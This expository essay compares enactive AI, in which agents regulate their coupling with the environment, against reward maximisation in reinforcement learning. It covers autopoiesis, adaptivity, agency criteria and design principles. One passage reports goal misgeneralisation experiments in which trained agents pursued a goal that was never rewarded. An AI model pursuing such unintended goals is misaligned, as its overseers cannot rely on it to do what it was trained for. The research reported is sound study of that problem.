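# Enactive AI: can regulating an agent's coupling with its environment replace reward maximisation as a design goal?

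## Coupling and reward: the two ideas being compared

Enactivism is a theory in cognitive science which holds that cognition is an organism's ongoing regulation of its interaction with its surroundings to keep itself going. Enactive AI is the attempt to design artificial agents on similar lines. Some researchers infer from the theory that designers should build agents to regulate their interaction with the environment rather than to maximise a single number, the reward used in reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward. The two approaches overlap, since a reinforcement learner also acts on its environment and senses the results at every step. How far they differ depends on what "coupling" means and which part of the design process "goal" refers to.

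### Enactivism and its strands

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enaction" in their book *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued against the view that the mind takes in information about a ready-made world, builds internal representations of it and computes over these to decide what to do. They proposed instead that organisms "bring forth" a world of things that matter to them (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Enactivism*). The same pond surface is a floor to a water strider but not to a dog. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) write in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* that natural cognitive systems are "simply not in the business of accessing their world" to build accurate pictures of it.

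The theory has since split into strands that differ in ways that matter for AI. The strand that most directly continues the 1991 book bases its account of cognition on life. In *The Enactive Approach*, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe basic cognition as "adaptive self-regulation in precarious conditions" more than as abstract problem solving. Events can be good or bad for a living body because it falls apart if it stops maintaining itself. This claim relies on the technical notions of autonomy (roughly, a network of processes that keep one another running) and adaptivity (the capacity to register and correct a drift towards breakdown).

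The sensorimotor strand, which goes back to a 2001 paper by Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, holds that perception is a skill, a practical grasp of how one's sensations change as one moves. *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) cites an experiment in which people had a single on-off light sensor fixed to one hand and felt a vibration in response to its signal. They could estimate the distance of a light source, but only by moving the arm along an arc that kept the sensor trained on the light. The information about distance was in the relation between the movement and the signal, so no single reading could supply it. Another, more radical strand, associated with Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, denies that basic capacities such as perceiving involve any representation but accepts that language does.

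*What Is Enactivism?* (2026) observes that writers usually take "enactivism" as an umbrella term for any approach that stresses recurrent loops of sensing and moving. As early as 2007, Di Paolo and colleagues complained that people were using "enactive" as a synonym for "active", and "situated" to mean no more than exchanging information with the environment, which practically every robot since the beginnings of AI could be said to do. The choice of strand matters to a designer because a robot that learns from reward can meet the main demand of the sensorimotor strand, provided that its movements shape what it senses and it learns to exploit this. But the life-based strand is concerned with where the agent's standards of good and bad come from, and a reward written by an engineer looks like the wrong kind of source.

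### Coupling

Two systems are coupled when each continuously influences how the other changes. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, gave AI researchers a general framework for this idea. He modelled the agent and its environment as two dynamical systems, that is, two sets of quantities with rules for how they change over time. In a simple form:

da/dt = A(a, S(e))

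de/dt = E(e, M(a))

Here *a* is the agent's internal state and *e* is the environment's state. The function S gives what the agent senses of the environment, and M gives the action that the agent's state produces. In the first equation, the agent's rate of change depends on its present state and what it senses. In the second, the environment's rate of change depends on its own state and the agent's action. Neither equation can be solved alone, because each contains the states of both systems.

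Balancing a stick upright on the palm is an everyday case. *The dynamics of perception and action* treats tasks of this sort, along with bouncing a ball on a racquet and braking a vehicle, as the joint behaviour of a coupled pair. Let θ be the tilt of the stick, ω the speed at which the tilt grows, L the stick's length, g the acceleration due to gravity and u the sideways acceleration of the hand. For small tilts, and with all the weight at the top of the stick, the environment obeys

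dθ/dt = ω and L · dω/dt = gθ − u

while a simple model of the person is

τ · du/dt = −u + kθ + cω

The person responds to the tilt with strength k and to its speed with strength c, and the hand lags by about τ. If the hand stays still, the term gθ makes any small tilt grow and the stick falls. The upright position is stable exactly when k > g and c > kτ, meaning that the response to tilt must outweigh gravity and the response to speed must make up for the lag. This condition depends on the environment (g) as well as the person (k, c and τ), so studying the person alone would not reveal whether the balancing will succeed. Enactivists and dynamical modellers mean this when they say that behaviour belongs to the coupled system.

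The mathematics does not require continuous time. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) sets out a step-by-step version in which the agent's state determines an action, the environment updates and returns a sensor value, and the agent's state then updates. The equations also do not determine where the agent ends. Buhrmann and colleagues divide the loop more finely into environment, body, sensors, internal state and motor commands, and they treat this division as a convention that an analyst need only apply consistently. The life-based enactivists disagree about living things. Di Paolo and Thompson hold that a living body actively produces and maintains the boundary between itself and its surroundings, regardless of where an observer finds it convenient to draw one.

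Coupling is very common, even among things that aren't agents. A river and its banks, for example, continuously reshape each other. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore require more than coupling of cognitive systems, which "actively regulate the conditions of their exchange with the environment". In this sense, an agent regulates its coupling when it changes the conditions of its own interaction with the environment rather than just undergoing it. Enactive AI offers this regulation as an alternative to reward.

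### Reinforcement learning and the reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning describes much the same loop in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's *state* and selects an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. For the stick, the state could be its tilt and how fast the tilt is changing, the action could be a push of the hand, and the reward could be +1 for every step on which the stick stays up.

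The agent's task is to make the *return* as large as possible, on average. The return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives later rewards more weight. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. For example, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Many learning methods estimate the *value* of each state, the return the agent can expect from that state onwards under its current policy, and shift the policy towards actions that lead to higher values.

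Different rewards can describe the same task. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 0 while the stick stays up and −1 when it falls. A fall after K further steps then contributes −γᴷ to the return. At γ = 0.9 this is about −0.35 for a fall after ten steps and about −0.005 for a fall after fifty, so the agent again does best by keeping the stick up as long as possible. The designer picks the numbers in either case. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the method relies on the user to define a reward function that encourages the desired behaviour. Practitioners count the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside the robot, because the agent must not be able to change it at will.

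This practice rests on a general claim, the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, put forward in 2004. According to this hypothesis, whatever people mean by a goal or purpose can be adequately described as getting the largest possible total, on average, of a single number received step by step. The claim is about what reward can express, and does not imply that brains or machines contain a reward signal, or that maximising reward is a sensible way to build everything. It holds only when preferences meet certain conditions, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cautions that the hypothesis excludes goals whose outcomes cannot be compared with one another.

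Sutton has since written sympathetically about enactivism. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) find that reinforcement learning resembles the enactive picture in its emphasis on action and continual interaction. They distinguish whether an agent can assess its own behaviour from whether the criteria for success come from the agent itself. A thermostat-like controller can assess its behaviour in a limited way, because it registers how far the present state is from a target. A reinforcement learner can also register whether a whole course of behaviour was good, given what it led to. But Rafiee and Sutton concede that its criteria for success do not come from the agent, because the reward function is supplied from outside, and they say the same of the controller's target. Replacing reward with a set point chosen by an engineer would therefore not resolve the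 life-based enactivist's complaint.

### Three readings of "design goal"

The proposal to replace reward with regulation as the design goal is ambiguous, because "design goal" may refer to the *training objective*, the quantity the learning or evolutionary process optimises; the *agent's norm*, the standard by which things go well or badly for the finished agent itself, if it has one; or the *success criterion*, what designers or users check to decide whether a system is good. Bowling and colleagues draw part of this distinction by separating an agent's own goals from a designer's goals for it.

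Beer's simulated agent shows how the readings differ. The agent, analysed in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, is a small disc that slides left and right while objects fall towards it. It has seven distance sensors and a network of fourteen model neurons, and its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer set the connection strengths by artificial evolution. Each candidate faced 24 falling objects and scored more for ending up close to circles and far from diamonds, and the procedure searched for the highest average score. The training objective was a single number to be maximised, much as in reinforcement learning, but the score applied to the candidate as a whole and the agent never received it.

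The finished agent works differently, because the score does not appear in the equations that govern it. It first centres the object in its field of view, then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans shrink until it is centred, but if it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. The agent's movements change its sensor values, which in turn change how it moves. This dependence on the coupled system has odd consequences. For example, the agent always catches a diamond that starts exactly above it, because body, network and scene are all symmetrical and nothing moves the agent to one side.

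Beer tested the best agent on 10,000 new trials with random starting positions. It averaged 97.08%, compared with 99.83% on the 24 trials used to evolve it. Some of the drop came from two ranges of starting positions where the agent did poorly on circles. These ranges lay between the positions used in evolution, so the training objective did not cover them.

Regulation replaced reward in the running of the finished agent, but not in the training objective. A strict enactivist would still deny that the agent has a norm of its own, since the network persists whether or not it catches anything. If the agent had a battery that only circles could recharge, and stopped permanently when the battery ran flat, one could argue that things go well or badly for the agent according to its charge. Regulating its contact with circles would then serve to maintain that charge. Evolution could still select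 for the highest catching score, and a customer could still judge the machine by the share of diamonds it avoids. An engineer could therefore adopt regulation as the agent's norm and keep maximisation as the training objective.

A finished agent may not pursue the objective it was trained on. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes experiments with simulated mice that were rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. When the cheese was in the corner, heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned the same return, and all the training methods did well. When the cheese was elsewhere, some of the trained policies missed it and went to the corner, a goal that the experimenters had never rewarded. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the general result that if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce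 an agent that pursues the wrong one in new conditions. The argument also applies to goals that do not involve maximising anything. An agent trained to keep its battery charge within a range could learn some other rule that happens to keep it there during training.

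## What it means for an agent to regulate its coupling

An agent can regulate its battery charge by keeping it within a safe range, but an engineer chose that range. Life-based enactivists think a living cell's own organisation determines what it can survive, and they base their concept of regulation on the cell.

### Self-production and precariousness

In 1971 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term *autopoiesis*, or self-production, for what they took to be the minimal organisation of life. In a single cell, a network of chemical reactions (the metabolism) makes its own components and the membrane around them. The membrane keeps the components from drifting apart, which would stop the reactions. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) uses a definition from Varela, in which a system is autopoietic if it is a network of processes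 whose products continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit.

Other writers soon applied the term to social institutions, and Varela complained that they were confusing autopoiesis with autonomy. He introduced *organisational closure* to describe autonomy, the wider idea. A system is organisationally closed when its processes depend on one another in a loop to continue, and together form a recognisable unit. The processes may be chemical reactions or patterns of activity in a nervous system. "Closure" refers only to the loop of dependence, so a closed system still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings.

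Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give a test for what belongs to such a system. A process belongs if it depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other. Sunlight enables much of what goes on in a plant but does not depend on the plant, so it belongs to the environment. They add that each process would run down if cut off from the rest. This *precariousness* rules out most machines. A clock's wheels need one another to turn, but a wheel removed from the clock remains intact, whereas a cell membrane decays unless the metabolism keeps repairing it.

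Froese and Ziemke say a system has *constitutive autonomy* when its processes produce and sustain one another, and thereby the system itself, under conditions that would otherwise break it up. They owe much of the idea to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that an organism has to keep going in order to exist, while a feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest. For example, a robot remains the same robot when its battery is flat.

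### Why survival alone is too crude a norm

Any living system can take some disturbance before it falls apart. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, describes this tolerance as a *viability set*, the range of states within which the system keeps its organisation. He assumes that the set has limits, which may shift over time.

Self-production on its own gives the system only an all-or-nothing norm. A system either has an autopoietic organisation or lacks it, so the only standard that follows is that anything short of destruction is good. By this standard a well-fed cell and a cell close to starvation are doing equally well. Destruction itself can hardly count as a bad experience for the system either, because, as Froese and Ziemke point out, no system remains for it to be bad for. Yet organisms respond to hunger long before it kills them. To account for this, Di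 Paolo adds a further capacity, *adaptivity*. The clauses of his definition each do some work:

- The system has the capacity "in some circumstances". It need not cope with every threat, so a bacterium that swims away from one poison and dies of another can still be adaptive.
- It regulates "its states and its relation to the environment". It may change itself, for instance by slowing its metabolism, or it may change the coupling, for instance by moving elsewhere.
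- It does so when its states are "sufficiently close to the boundary of viability". In the middle of the viability set, the definition requires nothing of it.
- It distinguishes *tendencies* and acts on them. That is, it responds differently according to whether its state is heading towards the boundary or away from it.
- It weakens or reverses a drift towards the boundary by enough to keep the state from crossing "with an outward velocity".

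The definition does not require the system to have an independent view of the outside world. Froese and Ziemke suggest that the system can gauge how serious a drift is from the extra effort needed to compensate for it.

### An energy store that runs down

Suppose a system has an energy store of 10 units, loses 1 unit at every step and dies when the store reaches zero. Food lies two steps away. While the system feeds, it takes in 3 units a step, for a net gain of 2.

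A merely tolerant system can absorb losses, and a bigger store would let it absorb more, but it behaves the same way with 9 units in store as with 1. An adaptive system compares its store at each step with the level at the previous step, and heads for food when the store is below 5 and falling.

| Step | Tolerant system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 4, sets off for food |
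| 8 | 2 | 2, reaches the food |
| 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0, dies | 6 |
| 12 | – | 10 |

The adaptive system has changed the drift in its store from −1 to +2 units a step. If it had found only a sheltered spot where it lost half a unit a step, it would have lasted longer, but the store would still have run out and the system would not have met the definition.

A system that detects the trend in its energy store has an advantage over one that registers only the level. If the store stands at 4 and the system is on a poor patch of food that yields a net gain of 1, a rule based on the level alone would send it on a risky journey to find something better. A system that registers the trend can stay, because its store is already recovering.

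The example also shows a gap in the definition. If the food were five steps away, a system that set off with 4 units would die on the way. It would need more units than the journey has steps. What counts as "sufficiently close" to the boundary therefore depends on the environment and on how fast the system can act, so it cannot be a fixed distance. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) raises this problem and adds that the definition leaves open how to measure tendencies and velocities.

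### A model in which the metabolism sets the limits

Zero was fatal in the example by stipulation. Barandiaran and Egbert instead wanted the limits to follow from the way a system maintains itself. They simulated a very simple metabolism in which A is the concentration of the self-producing chemicals and F is the concentration of food. With their constants filled in, A changes as follows:

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A

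The first term is the network turning food into more of itself. The second is the reverse reaction, which speeds up most when A is high and so limits growth, and the third is decay. If F stays at 1.4, the two stable outcomes are A = 0, which is death, and A ≈ 7.57. The tipping point between them is A ≈ 1.76. The cell recovers if A is above this value, but decay exceeds production if A is below it. If F stays below about 1.1, the cell dies however much A it starts with.

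These dynamics divide the living states into regions. In the *viable* region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay as they are. In the *precarious* region, it is alive but will die unless F rises. In the *terminal* region, no possible rise in F can save it, for example because the membrane lets food in too slowly. For every precarious state, Barandiaran and Egbert define the smallest constant increase in F that would bring the cell back to viability in time. They call the resulting map of required changes the *normative field*. A cell with plenty of A and little food needs a small increase, and a cell short of both needs a large one, so states can be better or worse by degrees.

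Barandiaran and Egbert next let the cell swim like the bacterium *E. coli*, going straight while the food concentration seems to be rising and turning at random when it seems to be falling. One simulated cell twice moved the wrong way and still recovered. Another died even though it was moving towards food in its last stretch. They count behaviour as following the norm if its effect correlates positively with the normative field, so a cell can follow the norm and still die.

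However, their model does not fully satisfy Di Paolo's definition. The swimming mechanism responded to F but not to A, the cell's own condition. As they acknowledge, it worked because more food was always good in this model. The metabolism established a norm, but the modellers had added the swimming mechanism separately, and it happened to follow that norm.

The normative field is also zero throughout the viable region, where the cell has nothing it needs to do, whereas a return-maximising agent always has reason to prefer a course of action with a higher return. Enactivists therefore still have to explain why one safe condition might be better than another. Barrett argues that enactive accounts are ambiguous about whether they have moved beyond a purely proscriptive view, in which the organism's organisation only rules out what would destroy it, and that adding adaptivity does not remove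 the ambiguity. Barandiaran and Egbert's field does have degrees, but these all derive from the need to avoid death, so they do not explain differences in value between safe conditions.

### Three conditions on agency

Adaptivity concerns what regulation achieves, but we also need to know when the system itself is doing the regulating. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it meets three conditions, which they call individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

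*Individuality* means the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own network of processes. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the agent is a source of the interaction. This is hard to pin down, since coupling by definition runs both ways. One might look at who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and spends very little, and gliding towards a target is still an action. One might instead measure statistically which side influences the other more. But gravity dominates the descent of a person who dives off a cliff just as it does the descent of a person who falls, and the physical difference between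 the two lies in a split second at the top. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle on a weaker notion, *modulation*. The earlier equations for the states of the agent (*a*) and the environment (*e*) now also depend on *q*, the set of conditions under which the two interact:

da/dt = A(a, e; q)

de/dt = E(e, a; q)

These equations are symmetrical. The asymmetry comes from a third, which holds only for some interval of time:

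Δp = H(a)

Here *p* is one or more of the conditions in *q*, and the agent's state changes it. The diver's leg muscles, for instance, end the contact with the ground and put the diver into free fall. The same movements a metre back from the edge would have a very different effect, so what an agent can modulate depends on its situation. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that modellers can often choose freely whether to treat something as a condition in *q* or as an ordinary variable.

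*Normativity* means that the modulation serves a norm that the system itself generates. On this account, modulation counts as regulation only if it meets this condition. Parkinson's tremors come from the person and affect how that person interacts with things, but they are not actions because they serve none of the person's own norms. Conversely, when a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth satisfies a norm of the kitten's body, but the mother does the modulating.

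Barandiaran and colleagues combine these conditions to define an agent as "an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and in doing so helps to sustain itself. They conclude that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. This would exclude an ordinary reinforcement learner, however well it performs.

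### Four test cases

The table applies the three conditions to a bacterium, two classic control devices and a hypothetical robot.

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium climbing a sugar gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its metabolism influences its swimming |
| Thermostat | No | Depends on the model | No |
| Watt governor | No | Depends on the model | No |
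| Robot that must keep moving on a table | No | Yes | No |

The bacterium is the standard example of a minimal agent. It produces its own membrane and metabolism, it changes course by changing how its flagella rotate, and the sugar it reaches keeps it alive. Barandiaran and colleagues specify a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. They leave open how to classify a mechanism that works independently of the rest of the organism, such as a reflex, even when its effects are useful. In their view, the agent as a whole must do the regulating, and a built-in controller with a fixed norm would act on the organism like an outside constraint. But Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the metabolism, though still integrated with it. It remains unclear how independent such a subsystem can be before the agent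 as a whole is no longer doing the regulating.

A thermostat fails on individuality and normativity because a factory made it, it lasts just as well switched off, and a householder chooses the target temperature. But it does switch the heating on and off, which seems to change the conditions of its interaction with the room.

The Watt governor, which kept steam engines at a steady speed, raises the same difficulty. The engine turns a spindle with two weights on hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) groups governors with swinging pendulums as systems that lack an agent's autonomy, and holds that such merely coupled systems cannot actively change their relation to the environment. But the governor does modulate the valve opening if we treat the opening as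 a condition on how the engine runs, whereas if we treat it as one more variable, the governor and the engine are simply two coupled systems. Interactional asymmetry therefore cannot settle this case without the other two conditions.

The robot, which comes from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, moves about on a table and must never come to rest or fall off the edge. It changes its own situation by turning when it senses the edge, so it arguably has interactional asymmetry. It lacks individuality in the required sense, because its activity does not produce or maintain the robot itself. Standing still would not harm it, and although a fall might break it, it would be safer in storage, doing nothing.

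### The argument that meaning requires self-production

Enactivists call an agent's treating of events as good or bad for its own continuation *sense-making*. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it. Froese and Ziemke maintain that sense-making requires both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity, the two properties from which they derive their design principles for enactive AI. The case for constitutive autonomy runs roughly as follows:

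1. In sense-making, events matter to the system itself, and not only to an observer or designer.
2. Events can matter to a system only if it has something at stake in them.
3. A system has something at stake only if its continued existence depends on what it does.
4. Only a constitutively autonomous system depends on its own activity in this way.
5. Therefore, sense-making requires constitutive autonomy.

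Premise 1 is close to a definition. Froese and Ziemke apply it to a robot with two inputs meant to represent hunger and thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but the two researchers regard calling it thirsty as a metaphor, because only the designer connects the signal with a need.

Premise 3, which comes from Jonas, is the most contentious. Froese and Ziemke admit in a note that grounding meaning in a precarious existence does not follow by logical necessity, and propose judging the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible. A critic could grant that organisms depend on their own activity and still deny that this dependence amounts to concern. The heat of a candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the flame goes out if this stops, but few people would say that anything matters to a flame. An enactivist can reply that the flame isn't adaptive, since it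 does not detect that it is running out of wax. That is a good reply, but it relies heavily on adaptivity, and a robot can also detect a trend and act on it.

Premise 4 is less restrictive than it looks, because Barandiaran and colleagues do not limit autonomy to metabolism. They allow that habits or patterns of neural activity might also sustain themselves. Kiverstein and colleagues report that researchers have turned to this *sensorimotor autonomy* because machines that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to build. Barandiaran (2025) restates the view in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, which traces agency from self-maintaining protocells up to human autonomy, with sensorimotor autonomy among the forms it takes. On this wider reading, a manufactured robot might have a stake in keeping up a pattern of behaviour. But a robot that loses a habit goes on existing, so the argument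 can no longer rely on the contrast between life and death that made premise 3 persuasive.

### The functionalist reply

Functionalists identify a mental capacity by what it does, not by its material or origin. Bourgine and Stewart (2004) define cognition in this way. They call a system cognitive if and only if its sensory inputs trigger actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint, and they leave open where the constraint comes from. The robot on the table therefore qualifies, although it does not produce itself. They also describe a simple chemical system that they regard as autopoietic, or self-producing, but to which they think sensation and action do not meaningfully apply. On their account, self-production is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. Bourgine (2010) restates this position.

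The energy store example shows why this view is appealing. An empty store is fatal to one system because its chemistry collapses, and to another because a programmer wrote an instruction to halt. If both set off for food at the same energy level and for the same reason, an observer who recorded their movements and energy levels would find no difference between them.

Froese and Ziemke object that imposed constraints can be arbitrary. Suppose the experimenter adds that the robot must stay on the left half of the table. The robot would then count as cognitive while it was on the left and stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, although nothing had changed for the robot. As stated, the objection leaves out part of Bourgine and Stewart's definition, which requires the robot's sensory inputs to trigger its actions *so as to* satisfy the constraint. A robot that stays on the left by luck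 does not meet that requirement. A robot that detects the middle line and turns back does, and its mechanism differs from that of the lucky robot. Froese and Ziemke could still answer that crossing the line has no consequences even for this robot.

Froese and Ziemke's other objection is stronger. Bourgine and Stewart count as an action any interaction that changes the nearby environment or the system's relation to it. Every coupled system meets this condition, so the definition does not distinguish what a system does from what merely happens to it. A functionalist could repair the definition by adding the idea of modulation, which does not by itself refer to self-production. Froese and Ziemke would find this insufficient, because they think the coupling can be called asymmetrical only relative to a system that constitutes its own identity.

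The dispute is about whether a norm's origin matters when two systems use the norm in the same way. An imposed constraint can be enough if cognition depends on how a system guides its behaviour. But if cognition requires that success and failure make a difference to the system, the constraint has to arise from what keeps the system in existence. Froese and Ziemke want AI that helps explain natural minds, and they accept that robots' lack of intentional agency may not matter to an engineer.

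On other views, an agent's norms depend on its origin but not on self-production. Barandiaran and Egbert describe the approach of the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who derives norms from natural selection. On this approach, a trait malfunctions when it fails to do what selection favoured it for doing. By analogy, Beer's evolved agent would fail by its own standard when it missed a circle, although its continued existence never depended on catching one. Defenders of the self-production account argue instead that selection favoured the trait because it already helped the organism maintain itself.

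Where a norm comes from can matter in practice when the system changes. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the minimum food level the cell needs to survive depends on its reaction rates. If its chemicals decayed four times as fast, that minimum would double, from about 1.1 to 2.2, without anyone resetting it. If an engineer had written the limit into a controller, it would stay at 1.1 unless the engineer had foreseen the change and programmed the limit to adjust. A functionalist can reply that an engineer could do that, and that the modellers themselves chose the simulated cell's reaction rates.

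## Design principles for enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke turned constitutive autonomy and adaptivity into two design principles for artificial systems. They meant these to supplement a list of principles for embodied AI by the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer and colleagues. Embodied AI relies more on a machine's body and its loops of sensing and moving than on abstract reasoning. Pfeifer's list includes a "value" principle, under which the designer builds in the robot's motivations, for example as an internal signal that marks some results as better than others. Froese and Ziemke reject this principle, as they reject talk of a thirsty robot, because the signal only complicates the path from sensors to motors.

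### The two principles and their readings

The *autonomy principle* (EAI-1 in their paper) requires a system to be capable of "generating its own systemic identity at some level of description", as a living cell is. The *adaptivity principle* (EAI-2) requires a system to be able to "actively regulate its ongoing sensorimotor interaction in relation to a viability constraint". This means the system must be able to change how it senses and acts to remain viable.

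Froese and Ziemke deliberately left open where the viability constraint comes from. On the weak reading of the adaptivity principle, a designer or an evolutionary algorithm may impose it. On the strong reading, it must arise from the processes by which the system maintains itself, so the system must already satisfy the autonomy principle. A robot that slows down as its motor approaches its burnout temperature is responding to a real property of the motor rather than an arbitrary number. But it satisfies only the weak reading, because it does not make or repair its motor.

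The weak reading lets researchers study regulation without first building something that produces itself. Biology partly justifies this shortcut, because organisms' regulatory mechanisms are partly decoupled from metabolism. The drawback is that satisfying the constraint does not guarantee useful behaviour. For example, Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to approach lights while keeping the activity of their model neurons within a set range. Froese and Ziemke point out that evolution could also produce a controller whose neurons return to this range while the robot continues to behave badly. They think designers can reduce this problem but never fully remove it as long as the constraint comes from outside.

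Some recent engineering proposals openly adopt the weak reading. *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) treats enaction as an "organizational constraint", meaning that a system should monitor and regulate the conditions that keep its coupling with the environment coherent. It does not claim that such a system is conscious or has a biological body. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) is inspired by how the body senses its own internal state. It contrasts organisms, which generate their own viability constraints, with most artificial systems, which follow externally defined objectives. To address this difference, it proposes letting internal variables shape what a system does and learns. But if engineers choose the variables and their safe ranges, the constraint is still external.

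### Designing the conditions in which an agent forms

In embodied AI, the designer builds an agent, and the desired behaviour emerges when the agent interacts with its environment. The autonomy principle instead requires the designer to create an environment in which an agent forms and then behaves as desired. Froese and Ziemke call this the problem of engineering *second-order emergence*. Suppose a chemist wants cells that clean up a pollutant. She would look for a mixture of chemicals in which cells form by themselves and need the pollutant as food, rather than assemble a cell and equip it to seek the pollutant.

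This appears to rule out the two most popular ways of making autonomous robots, explicit design and artificial evolution. If a designer fully specifies what a system is, the system has no identity left to generate. Di Paolo and colleagues add that a system that cannot regenerate its own constitution may learn and adapt, but will at some level be limited by its design. The argument against artificial evolution is that natural selection works on organisms that already maintain themselves and reproduce, so it does not explain how their organisation arises. An evolutionary algorithm likewise needs candidates to score, and a programmer has to specify roughly what they are. Beer, for instance, decided how many sensors and neurons his circle-catching agent would have. Because neither method seems to work, Froese and Ziemke call the autonomy principle the *hard problem of enactive AI*.

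Both arguments are weaker than they seem. If a chemist assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, it would feed and repair its membrane like any other bacterium, and its own activity would sustain it from then on. Froese and Ziemke themselves write in a note that whether a system is autopoietic depends on what kind of system it is, not on where it came from. The idea of explicit design is therefore not contradictory, but nobody knows how to carry it out. Evolution cannot start from nothing, but an algorithm could score chemical mixtures instead of agents, by whether self-maintaining cells form in them. Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, explored whether evolutionary methods could help with this kind of problem.

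The principle conflicts with a common way of organising research. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) criticises machine learning for largely sidestepping autonomy and often treating it as a feature to add later. If autonomy consists in how a system keeps itself in existence, engineers cannot add it to a finished system as they might add a camera or a memory.

### The robustness expected in return

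Froese and Ziemke expect solving the hard problem to have a practical benefit. An ordinary homeostatic device protects only the variables it regulates. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20°C but does not repair its own corroding contacts, and when these fail it can no longer control the temperature. A self-producing system maintains its whole organisation, including the regulating mechanism, a property they call *holistic robustness*.

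They also hope to make progress on the frame problem, the long-standing difficulty of getting an AI system to identify which of countless facts are relevant to what it is doing. A self-maintaining system's needs would determine from the start what matters in its surroundings, so it would not have to sort neutral facts by relevance. Adaptivity would then help it cope when the context changes. They acknowledge an objection from the cognitive scientist David Kirsh that the same failure can require different remedies in different situations, so a system that detects only that something has gone wrong may be unable to determine what to change.

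These are hopes, because Froese and Ziemke had no self-producing machine to compare with an ordinary one. Living cells repair themselves, which supports the general idea. But this kind of robustness protects the system's own organisation, so it helps with the designer's task only if the system must do that task to maintain itself. If the chemist's cells found another food, they could thrive without removing the pollutant.

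### Types of system

Froese and Ziemke classify systems by whether their existence depends on their activity. A Type I system exists whether or not it does anything, whereas a Type II system must keep producing itself to exist. The letters a, b and c mark increasing control over interaction with the environment.

| Type | Produces itself? | Interaction with the environment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
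| Ia | No | Minimal | Expert system, which answers specialist questions using stored rules |
| Ib | No | Loop of sensing and moving | Beer's circle-catching agent |
| Ic | No | Loop that the system adjusts to meet an imposed constraint | Di Paolo's light-seeking robots |
| IIa | Yes | Minimal | Bourgine and Stewart's simulated cell |
| IIb | Yes | Loop of sensing and moving | Simulated cell that drifts towards its raw material |
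| IIc | Yes | Loop that the system adjusts to meet a constraint of its own | None |

In Bourgine and Stewart's cell, molecules of a raw material seep in through a spherical membrane, whose inner surface helps pairs of them combine into repair molecules. Pieces of the membrane decay and leave holes. When a repair molecule reaches a hole, it attaches there and becomes a new piece of membrane. The repair molecules thus maintain the membrane that makes their formation possible.

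Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki created the drifting cell by letting the pieces of a simulated membrane move, join and drop out. Without a built-in steering mechanism, the cell moved towards higher concentrations of its raw material because its membrane broke and healed more often on the side facing away from them. Round cells followed the gradient faster than spiky ones. Froese and Ziemke suggest that a cell that could control how fast its membrane lost pieces, and so its shape, might be a step towards Type IIc.

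In 2009 they reported that nobody had made a Type IIc system. Barandiaran and Egbert's later model of a swimming cell would still fall short, because they added the swimming mechanism separately from the metabolism. In 2024 Nehaniv and a co-author presented a computer model of a self-producing system without an enclosing boundary, which extends the range of Type IIa systems but is not Type IIc. Rafiee and Sutton concluded in 2026 that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

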